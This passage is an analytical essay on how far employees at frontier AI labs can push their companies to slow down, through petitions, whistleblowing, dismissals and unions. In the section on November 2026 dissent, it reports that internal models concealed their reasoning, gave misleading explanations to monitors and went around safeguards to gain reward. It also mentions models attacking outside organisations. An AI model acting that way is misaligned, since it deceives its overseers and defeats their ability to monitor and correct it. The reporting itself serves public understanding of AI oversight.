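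The 97% therefore probably overstates how many employees sincerely wanted Altman back. The 3.3% may well understate how many would like labs to be able to slow down, because it leaves out those who agreed but never got around to signing. Even so, a campaign for a slower OpenAI might not attract more than 3% of the staff. The 2023 signatories threatened to resign, whereas the 2026 signatories only signed a request that their employer supported. If the request had been to hold back the next model, and signing had put their jobs at risk, some of them would surely not have signed.

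A petition also gives people no way to vote against it. In a late 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers a more balanced question. It asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. About 2,800 people who had published at leading AI venues took part, though each answered only some of the questions.

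That assumption removes the fear that a rival would gain from a slowdown, yet only about a third of the researchers wanted one. But many of them worked at universities, and they answered almost three years before the Hugging Face incident, so their answers are a poor guide to opinion inside a frontier lab in 2026.

### The dissent reported in November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported on disagreements inside OpenAI and Anthropic after speaking to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. It reported that many employees had come to doubt that the companies could ever safely release some of their most powerful internal models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, other insiders thought the problems could be fixed, and some wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

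"Ever" goes further than most arguments over a launch date. A delay normally helps by giving testers time to find out whether a model is safe, but the employees worried that more time might not answer that question. During reinforcement learning, a capable model can learn to get high scores by going around its safeguards. Testers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but some internal models were reportedly concealing their reasoning or producing misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

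Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, had made a similar argument publicly in September. Wright quotes him as writing that models were becoming so aware of their situation that they "will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not". If he is right, a model could pass every test without its testers learning how it would behave after release.

One option under discussion was to keep the most capable models inside the company. Another, according to BusinessToday's *'Stop training new models'*, was to offer limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Neither would stop the labs from using the models to build the next ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI had warned in a comment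 on the July statement that rules covering only public models could "slow access without slowing the frontier". An employee who wants a model never to be released would ask management for something quite different from one who wants training to stop.

The complaints in this report, unlike the July statement, were partly about management. Several employees felt executives had become "out of touch" with how serious the risks were and feared these executives would put profit first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. In reply, OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

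With that many sources, the disagreement is almost certainly real, but its size is much harder to judge. The sources were anonymous, and some were outside the two companies, according to Інше ТВ's *Біда. Розробники ШІ вже не знають, як його контролювати* (2026), a detailed Ukrainian account of the report. The companies together employ perhaps 16,000 people. Alarmed employees also have more reason to talk to a journalist than those who think things are going well, so the "many" may be a small minority of staff, or a majority of the few who have worked with these models.

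Opinion also seems to have changed during 2026. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, said that attitudes among people he knew at the labs had begun to shift in June, as internal tests showed more capable and more persistent models. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) thought the Hugging Face incident had started a broader change in the labs' thinking about how to build larger models safely. By September there was an "existential debate" inside OpenAI over how far and how fast to go, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). All three accounts are informal, but if they are right, employees' views depend a good deal on what the latest models do. The number who want to slow down could therefore grow after another serious incident or shrink after a quiet year.

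### Shares, belief and the fear of rivals

Employees who worry about the pace still have reasons not to push for a slower one, most obviously that they own part of the company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after only four months, publicly warning that AI could end humanity. He said that employees' shares didn't start to vest until they had been there six months, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

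Coxon had also signed the July statement, while he was still in line for those shares. He lost nothing by signing but gave up all of the shares when he resigned. Anthropic's founders also signed, despite their large holdings. Shares probably discourage people more from asking their own company to slow down than from supporting a slowdown across the industry, because a lab that stops alone may lose customers to its rivals. If all the labs stop together, each has a better chance of keeping its place.

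The size of a holding also matters, and wealthy early employees may feel freer to argue for a delay than the newcomers who now make up most of the company. Suppose a delay would cut Anthropic's share price by 10%. An employee with the average stake of about $44 million would lose $4.4 million on paper but still have nearly $40 million, and many people in that position would hardly notice a difference in how they live. A recent recruit with far fewer shares, most of them unvested, would lose less money but may need it much more.

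Pledges to give shares away change the incentive less than they seem to. Some of Anthropic's employees have pledged part of their equity to charity. They no longer get richer when the price of those shares rises, but they may still want it to rise because the charity would receive more. If the shares have not vested, they also have to stay at the company before they can donate them. Zvi noted in November that Coxon himself had later pledged to donate his equity. This presumably meant holdings in other companies, because none of his Anthropic shares had vested.

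Many employees who resist a slower pace probably do so more because they believe in the work than for money. People who think building advanced AI is a mistake mostly don't apply to frontier labs, and the people who do apply tend to believe in what they are making. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought the most likely outcomes of AI were good, but he signed the July statement because he considered the chance of a catastrophe high enough to take seriously. For someone with that outlook, a delay harms people as well as the business, because it postpones any medicines or scientific discoveries that the next model might help produce.

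Others fear that if their lab slows down, a less careful one will get ahead. Fortune (2026) describes this as a belief that no rival would act as responsibly, so their own company has the best chance of working out how to build very powerful AI safely. An employee who accepts this can be extremely worried about AI and still want their lab to stay in front. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that people at the company believe AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He also wrote that there was no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. But he thought Anthropic was "trying its best", and he did not resign.

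## Can employees object without losing their jobs?

Employees who want their lab to slow down have to consider what the company could do to them for saying so. Signing the July statement carried little risk because management supported it. Objecting to a particular launch, or telling an outsider about it, is riskier.

### What a company can do to a dissenter

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, where most employment is "at will", meaning an employer can dismiss someone at any time without giving a reason, unless its real reason is illegal. An employee who contests a dismissal therefore has to argue that the company's motive was illegal, and companies rarely write such motives down.

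In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and most of her former colleagues probably can't either.

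Employees who are dismissed also lose their unvested shares. Someone with $3 million of stock that vests evenly over four years would forfeit $2.25 million if dismissed after one year. Foreign employees on H-1B visas generally have 60 days after their job ends to find another sponsor or leave the country.

A company can also invoke confidentiality. Frontier labs keep test results, launch schedules and model designs secret, so an employee can hardly explain to an outsider why a launch is rushed without breaking a contract.

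A manager can take the milder step of cutting a critic off from information, either by moving them to another project or by no longer inviting them to the meetings where colleagues discuss test results. The critic keeps their job and has little basis for a lawsuit, but no longer knows enough to object.

### How OpenAI tied shares to silence

Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. The company could also exclude former employees from its tender offers, which were almost their only chance to sell those shares.

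Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as it neared human-level AI. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that he gave up equity to stay free to criticise the company, and Sayidali and colleagues put his stake at nearly $2 million.

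Vox published the terms on 17 May. Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that contained similar powers. Within days the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. Kokotajlo kept his shares. By August Altman had announced that the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions for cancelling vested equity were gone, according to an article carried by CapEdge.

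The threat seems to have worked even though OpenAI never carried it out. Each departing employee had to decide alone whether to sign, and those who signed could not warn the people who left after them. The threat also made former employees' silence misleading, since some may have had criticisms they kept to themselves.

OpenAI kept in place the ordinary duty to protect its secrets. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that the company's severance and confidentiality agreements were illegally restrictive. Senators also asked Altman whether such agreements had kept staff from warning regulators, Whistleblower Network News reported in *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

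### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies for four things:

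1. **No agreements against criticism over risk, and no loss of vested benefits for it.** OpenAI has largely met this request. Anthropic's 2025 scaling policy also ruled out non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.
2. **An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body.** Labs have met this in part. California now requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, and complaints through Anthropic's can reach a director. But these channels lead to people inside the company.
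3. **A culture of open criticism, with trade secrets protected.** OpenAI says it has one. Three researchers it dismissed in 2026 say it is losing it.
4. **No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.** No leading lab appears to have agreed to this.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because employees would decide for themselves when the other routes had failed. An employee might be wrong about the danger, and a lab can't make a published design secret again. If the company doesn't agree to the request, though, an employee whose managers have ignored a serious warning has to stay silent or risk losing their job.

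### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI had earlier dismissed two safety researchers over alleged leaks, in April 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov had both worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also said he had earlier sent directors a memo criticising the company's security, and that OpenAI gave this as one reason for dismissing him. The company denied that his concerns had led to the dismissal.

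The 2026 dispute was similar but drew far more attention. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni studied how to keep a model's written reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang coined the term "pacing" and co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

Most of what follows comes from Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation. That summer the three were worried about new model designs that do more of their reasoning internally and write less of it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for labs to avoid such designs, and by August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a director and a senior executive, had permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and removed company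 secrets before sharing it with him.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak and Greenblatt communicated through OpenAI's Slack and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

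On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some chats with Greenblatt were set to delete themselves. About a week later, on 1 October, the company summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

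*OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, in Financial Express, reproduces a statement from OpenAI's research leaders explaining the dismissals. The leaders said an investigation had found that the three broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They also said the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. KJZZ reported that OpenAI told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators. OpenAI has given no details in public.

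The researchers gave their account in a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking the story about Astra and say the story undermined their efforts to get labs to agree on limits. They say they followed the company's rules for dealing with outsiders, which OpenAI was still writing during the investigation.

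Korbak, Balesni and Wang each remember a different reason for their dismissal. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, though communicating with METR was his job. Balesni says he heard that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she heard it was because she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she says she asked IT to remove it. She says she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. A company spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI did not object to the access itself.

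Both sides agree that the researchers talked to outsiders, that some of them used Signal and that OpenAI had not approved it for this purpose. They disagree about whether any confidential information left the company, whether the rules were clear at the time and what the real motive was. OpenAI could settle some of this by publishing evidence, but says it keeps employment matters private. The researchers can't produce messages that were automatically deleted, although Korbak points out that many people in Silicon Valley use auto-delete as a basic security measure.

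Even the three researchers OpenAI fired don't seem equally sure about the motive. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor AI, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni later wrote that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia", quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

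Both accounts could be partly true, because the researchers wanted labs to avoid certain designs for safety reasons, and a lab's designs are among its most valuable secrets. Anyone who discusses the danger with an outsider will come close to revealing those secrets, so a company that guards them closely will make the danger harder to discuss. Anthropic has the same problem. In its agreement to give METR's staff "employee-like access", it tells employees not to share information about model architectures.

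The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to protect staff who work with them, and not to proceed with developments that make models harder to monitor. The last request directly concerns pace and is more specific than anything in the July statement. OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed that keeping models monitorable required a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. That is not a promise to hold back a design even if other companies don't. The company has since described a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers assessed its safety systems from the inside, but METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share.

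Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear is plausible, since staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs but don't know exactly which rules those three broke. Some insiders did talk to Axios in November, but their anonymity makes it harder for managers or directors to ask them what they have seen.

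On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they also asked what the three had shared, with whom and why that justified dismissal, and requested answers by 13 November. Such a letter can embarrass a company, but the company does not have to reply.

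### What the law protects

The United States has no single whistleblower law, so an employee's protection depends on where they work, what they report and to whom. The table sets out the main rules as of December 2026.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | A lawsuit, a court order against retaliation, legal fees |
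| California's general labour law | Any employee | A breach of law or regulation | A government body or a superior | Damages and a civil penalty |
| New York's labour law | Current and former employees, and some contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A superior, or a public body, normally after telling the employer | Reinstatement, back pay, a civil penalty |
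| US securities law | Mainly staff of listed companies | Fraud against investors and related breaches | A superior, Congress or federal agencies | Reinstatement and back pay, doubled in some cases |
| EU whistleblower directive | Staff, former staff and contractors | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The employer or a public authority; the public if those fail or the danger is imminent | Set by each country; the employer must prove that a dismissal had another cause |

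SB 53 is the only one of these laws written for AI developers, but it is narrow. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also excludes many of the scarce people who train the models, because it covers only employees whose job includes managing safety risks. Its rules on proof are more generous to employees. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

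New York's law sets a lower threshold for the danger, as Sayidali and colleagues note, but it helps few of the researchers who work in California. British law covers Google DeepMind's staff in London and protects reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger. Securities law became more relevant to Anthropic when it listed its shares in November, because employees could then report that the company had misled investors about its safety practices.

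The three OpenAI researchers would have had trouble relying on SB 53 to protect their conversations with Greenblatt, because the law does not cover disclosures to a nonprofit or a journalist. They might have a better case over their warnings inside the company, if they had good reason to think that unreadable models created a catastrophic risk. They would still have to show that those warnings contributed to their dismissal.

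Congress is considering broader protection. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger, even if nothing illegal has happened. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026) explains that they could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and that a worker who faced retaliation could get their job back and double their lost pay. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

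In June Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress normally has to pass. But a Senate vote to begin debating the bill failed in July, and debate had not started by early November, MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported.

### A rushed launch that breaks no law

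Suppose a researcher in San Francisco tests whether new models can carry out cyberattacks. She wants six weeks to test the next model, but her managers give her two because a rival is about to launch. Her tests find nothing alarming, but she thinks they were too short to find much. She knows of no law that requires longer tests.

An employee who complains to her manager that nobody has looked hard enough for dangers probably has no protection in California. The state's general law does not help her, because she is not reporting a breach of any rule. Even if her job brings her under SB 53, she would need reasonable cause to believe in a specific, catastrophic danger, which her complaint does not identify. She would probably be unprotected in New York too, because the law there also requires a specific danger.

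Suppose the model broke into a copy of a hospital's computer system during a test. In New York, an employee could report a specific danger to patients. In California, she would also need good reason to think the harm might pass the law's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. Under Grassley's bill, she would not need to meet this extra condition.

An employee's best option in California may be to read the safety framework that her employer has to publish. If the company promises six weeks of testing and does two, she can report a breach of SB 53, however small the danger. If it promises only "appropriate" testing, she has no clear breach to report, and her protection again depends on how serious the danger is. A vague framework therefore gives managers more freedom and employees less protection. She might also have a claim under labour law if she and a colleague complained together about their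 own working conditions, though a worry about public safety alone may not count.

Even if the law fully protects an employee who objects to a launch two weeks away, the company can still launch on schedule. The law limits what her employer may do to her but gives her no right to delay the product.

### From a protected report to a later launch

A report can delay a launch only if it reaches someone able and willing to delay it. California's attorney general can receive a warning, but SB 53 gives that office no general power to hold back a model. A lawsuit over retaliation can take years, while OpenAI released Astra within a month of its first warning. The managers and directors who read a report usually affect release pace more than the court that might later protect the employee who wrote it.

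In 2026, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a republished New York Times investigation, reported that the executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no new security measures. OpenAI says that it takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them. The schedule did not change, but nothing in the report suggests that the company punished the two employees.

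In September OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. They seem to have done so as part of their normal work, and managers agreed with them. SB 53 covers reports to a superior, so it may have protected some of those warnings, but there is no sign that anyone needed to invoke it. The law was probably in force on both occasions, but by September OpenAI's models had attacked other organisations and the company was already pausing some of its most advanced training.

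## Can employees organise?

OpenAI's executives would have found it harder to turn down two hundred employees complaining about poor monitoring than the two who emailed them. But employees who agree with a complaint may each wait until enough colleagues have joined it. After Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in September, one employee wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Some of Coxon's colleagues had apparently shared his worries for a while but mostly told only one another.

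### Ten people and a petition

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that what a group does can depend on small differences in how many others each person needs to see act before joining in. Suppose ten employees all want to delay a launch, and one of them posts a petition on an internal page where everyone can see who has signed.

| Employee | Signs once this many others have signed |
|---|---|
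| Ana | 0 |
| Ben | 1 |
| Two colleagues | 2 |
| Two colleagues | 3 |
| Two colleagues | 4 |
| Two colleagues | 5 |

Ana signs, and then Ben does. The next two people sign because two others have, two more sign because four have, and soon all ten have signed.

Now suppose Ben is on parental leave. Ana signs and nobody follows, because everyone else needs to see at least two names before signing. Managers see one signature and conclude that one person objects, although none of the ten employees has changed their opinion.

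Hidden signatures can solve this. Suppose someone outside the company collects the names and publishes them only if at least six people sign. Nobody in the example needs more than five others to join them, so all nine can sign without the risk of being named alone, and the petition appears with nine names. The collector also has to verify that each signature belongs to a real employee. Otherwise, signatories can't be sure that their colleagues have signed too, and managers can dismiss the anonymous entries as fakes.

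British unions already use a version of this method. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* promises that the unions will share signatories' names only with an official body, not with Google. That body checks the level of support in confidence.

Secrecy is much less useful in a strike, because managers can usually see who has stopped work. Striking is also riskier than signing, so most people will want more colleagues to join them before they take part. A clear target may help them judge whether enough will. In *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026), a Meta employee in London who was organising colleagues said they needed 500 people to sign up to get a recognised union.

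### The case for unions at AI companies

In November 2026 the writer Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that safety-minded employees who stay at their labs should organise. He doesn't think they need an officially recognised union. US law protects "concerted activity", in which two or more employees act together over working conditions. Alexander suggests that even two people who call themselves a research council would qualify. The company could not lawfully dismiss them for belonging to the council, planning demands together or striking over working conditions.

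Alexander's argument relies much more on researchers' scarcity than on the law. A coffee chain can easily replace striking workers, so those workers need all the legal protection they can get. If a dozen top AI researchers threatened to leave, he argues, their company would want to negotiate whether or not the law required it.

In the bargaining model, a dozen employees may be too few to change a launch date. The earlier invented figures put the cost of losing each person who trains the models at $100 million and the cost of a one-month delay at $1 billion. With those figures, management would agree to the delay only if it thought twelve such people were more than 83% likely to leave. An organisation could help by recruiting more people and making their threat to leave more believable.

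Some safety demands also concern working conditions. Alexander's examples are protection for whistleblowers, outside audits and the staffing of safety teams. He thinks the automation of AI research would be an especially good issue to start with, because it threatens researchers' jobs and so might attract colleagues who don't worry much about AI risk. A general fear that AI will destroy the world probably wouldn't count as a concern about working conditions, because on his reading of the law the harm has to fall more heavily on the workplace than on everything else. Employees could still strike over a demand based on that fear, but the company could lawfully dismiss them for it.

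Alexander also thinks organised staff could hold a company to its promises, for instance by demanding that it let in outside evaluators by a certain date. This could help even executives whom the staff trust, because outsiders would have more reason to believe a promise to delay training if a group of employees had said it would object publicly to any breach.

Some AI employees have begun to organise. The Irish Times reported that the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff started as an informal side project to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers act collectively. Alexander writes that the coalition supports employees who want to organise and is studying ways to do so. That makes it closer to a support network than a union. Alexander is in touch with organisers and vouches for them, so he is partly an advocate.

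### How far US labour law goes

Alexander is right that the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. But the protection has gaps that matter a good deal at a frontier lab.

The National Labor Relations Act excludes supervisors, whom it defines by their authority, whatever their job title. A supervisor can use independent judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or to effectively recommend such actions. The courts also exclude managers who shape company policy. A researcher who works on experiments without directing anyone is probably an employee under the Act. The head of a pretraining team probably isn't, so the company could lawfully dismiss that person for joining a strike, even though team heads are among the people a lab would find hardest to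 replace.

The Act also gives weak protection to complaints about danger to the public. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled that it did not protect nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because the call concerned the residents' welfare and not the nurses' own working conditions. An engineer who warns that a model could harm its users is in a similar position. But the Board's interpretations change as presidents appoint new members.

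The Act also gives little protection to employees who refuse one task while doing the rest of their paid work, a refusal the Board generally treats as a partial strike. Alexander imagines researchers jointly refusing to switch to a model design that is harder to monitor. They would have more legal protection if they stopped work altogether, but only if the dispute was about their working conditions.

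Even a protected strike has risks. Alexander notes that a company can replace strikers and then dismiss them because their jobs are taken. Strictly speaking, workers who strike over pay or conditions keep a right to return when a suitable job opens, but they may wait a long time for one.

Alexander accepts much of this but thinks legal protection would matter little, because a lab would be very reluctant to lose dozens of good researchers and to be in the news for dismissing them. That may be true of dozens, but OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October despite the likely publicity.

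A union that won a majority vote could oblige a US company to bargain in good faith over pay, hours and working conditions, but the company wouldn't have to agree to anything. Alexander doesn't expect AI staff to form this kind of union, because it would limit how freely their organisation could campaign on other subjects.

### Agreements between staff at different labs

Alexander's most ambitious claim is that workers at competing labs could make agreements their employers cannot. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. According to The Irish Times, Anthropic and OpenAI were afraid in September of legal trouble if they agreed to slow down together. Alexander argues that negotiations between unions attract less scrutiny.

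His example concerns looped transformers, a model design that could make an AI's reasoning harder to monitor. Suppose OpenAI's managers tell staff they have to build one because Anthropic will otherwise do it first. OpenAI's staff organisation calls its counterpart at Anthropic, which promises to strike if Anthropic builds one. If both groups are believable, neither company needs to fear that the other will get ahead. The problem is much like the one with the petition, except that here two companies will each hold back only if the other does.

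US antitrust law treats workers differently from businesses. The Clayton Act of 1914 states that human labour is not an article of commerce. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled that unions are generally exempt from antitrust law when they pursue their own interests and do not combine with non-labour groups. But in 1945 it found that an electricians' union had lost its exemption by joining with local manufacturers and contractors to shut out competitors. In 1965 it held that a union could also lose the exemption by agreeing with one group of employers on terms to impose on others.

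Two staff groups that acted on their own would therefore have a reasonable defence, but it would be much weaker if their chief executives had encouraged the deal. Alexander admits that his example may be borderline legal, especially if it looked like an unofficial bargain between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. He would still welcome it, partly because a court case might take longer than the development of human-level AI.

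The subject of the agreement is another problem, because the exemption exists mainly so that workers can bargain over pay, hours and conditions. A deal about which models companies may build also restricts what customers can buy, and a court might treat it like any other restraint of trade.

Such a deal would cover only the labs whose staff had joined it. Alexander concedes that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the design, but hopes that an agreement between two leading labs would give governments a starting point.

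### The Google DeepMind campaign

DeepMind's staff in London have come closest to forming a recognised union at a frontier lab. Their campaign is about military use of AI and the right to refuse work, not the pace of releases.

Google workers' demand for union recognition grew out of anger that the company had dropped its commitment not to use its AI for weapons or surveillance in 2025. Staff also objected to the Israeli military's use of Google's technology and, in spring 2026, to an agreement that let the Pentagon use its models for classified work. In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, a software developer at DeepMind said that managers had ignored two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures, and that staff received "non-answers" when they raised the matter at company meetings.

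In early May two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, asked Google to recognise them as representatives of at least 1,000 London staff. CWU members at DeepMind had voted 98% in favour. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, they had four demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military
- the return of the commitment not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools
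- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds

Only people who had already joined the union could vote, so the 98% is not comparable to the near-unanimous letter at OpenAI in 2023. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) doesn't give the number of voters, so the result doesn't show how much of the workforce supported the campaign. Google DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that "there has been no vote to unionize", which was accurate in the sense that its staff as a whole had not yet voted.

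On 19 May the company rejected voluntary recognition and instead offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying it had declined the request "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday". Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that the offer opened a 20-working-day period for negotiation and delayed any attempt to force recognition. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent tribunal that can order an employer to recognise a union.

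The rules on union recognition had recently become easier for unions. Since April 2026, according to *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), a union no longer has to show in advance that most workers are likely to support it. Parliament also abolished a rule that at least 40% of the workers concerned had to vote yes. Under the official guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, only 10% of those workers need to be union members when the union applies, and the union wins recognition if most of those who vote support it.

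In a group of 1,200, the unions would need 120 members to apply. If 500 people voted, 251 votes in favour would be enough, whereas the old rule would have required 480. But a union that loses must normally wait three years before it can try again with the same group.

*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 1 December 2026) reported that about 1,200 London staff would vote soon. The organisers hoped that more than half would take part. The vote could be delayed until early 2027, because the two sides may first have to settle which jobs the union would cover, and the procedure allows several weeks for each stage.

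The employees Steinhorn interviewed said DeepMind initially told staff that unions were undemocratic, but they also described managers as timid about opposing the campaign. Another union, Prospect, secured the right to speak to Google's UK staff in November, according to Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules*.

### Research strikes

DeepMind staff have also considered what they call research strikes, which Computer Weekly describes as refusing work that should significantly improve core products such as the Gemini assistant. Gemini would keep running, so customers might notice nothing for months, but the next version would arrive later or improve less. This tactic targets the pace of development more directly than any other form of employee pressure.

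No research strike seems to have taken place by early December 2026. The nearest thing was a one-person protest by Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind researcher who resigned in October. She used sick leave and holiday to stop working after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said later. She told Steinhorn that the labs could not cope with a strike because their systems need constant work, though she was not suggesting one was close.

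A research strike would be hard to organise because research progress is irregular even when everyone is trying. Managers might take weeks to notice that people had stopped looking for improvements. Strikers would also struggle to tell whether their colleagues had stopped, so anyone waiting for others to act first would have little evidence that they had. A more visible action, such as refusing to start new training runs, would partly solve this.

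British unions can legally organise members to refuse some duties after a formal ballot, if the dispute qualifies, but the employer may withhold pay. In the United States, the same action would usually be an unprotected partial strike.

### Could a union bargain over a launch date?

According to Steinhorn, DeepMind has told the organisers that even a recognised union could make it negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts and technologies staff work on. The official guidance largely supports this position. Recognition through the tribunal covers pay, hours and holidays, and other subjects only if both sides agree. Google could therefore refuse to discuss a union's request to delay a model.

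A strike over the launch date would also be legally risky. As Oxford University Press' *Additional chapter* on trade unions explains, British law protects industrial action from lawsuits only if it is part of a trade dispute. The *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* requires such a dispute to be wholly or mainly about matters such as terms of employment, dismissals, discipline or the allocation of work, and a product's release date is not one of them. A dispute over individual employees' right to refuse certain projects is more likely to qualify, because it concerns the work they have to do.

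A union might still affect a launch through working hours, which the employer has to discuss. Suppose 20 people have 6,000 hours of safety testing left. If each works 60 hours a week, they will finish in five weeks. If the union wins a 40-hour limit, they will need seven and a half weeks. But management could avoid the delay by adding testers or cutting the tests, and shorter testing could leave the public worse off. So the union would also need an agreement on how much testing each model gets, which management could refuse to negotiate.

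A right to refuse work would also do little to delay a launch unless many people used it at once or the few who used it were very hard to replace.

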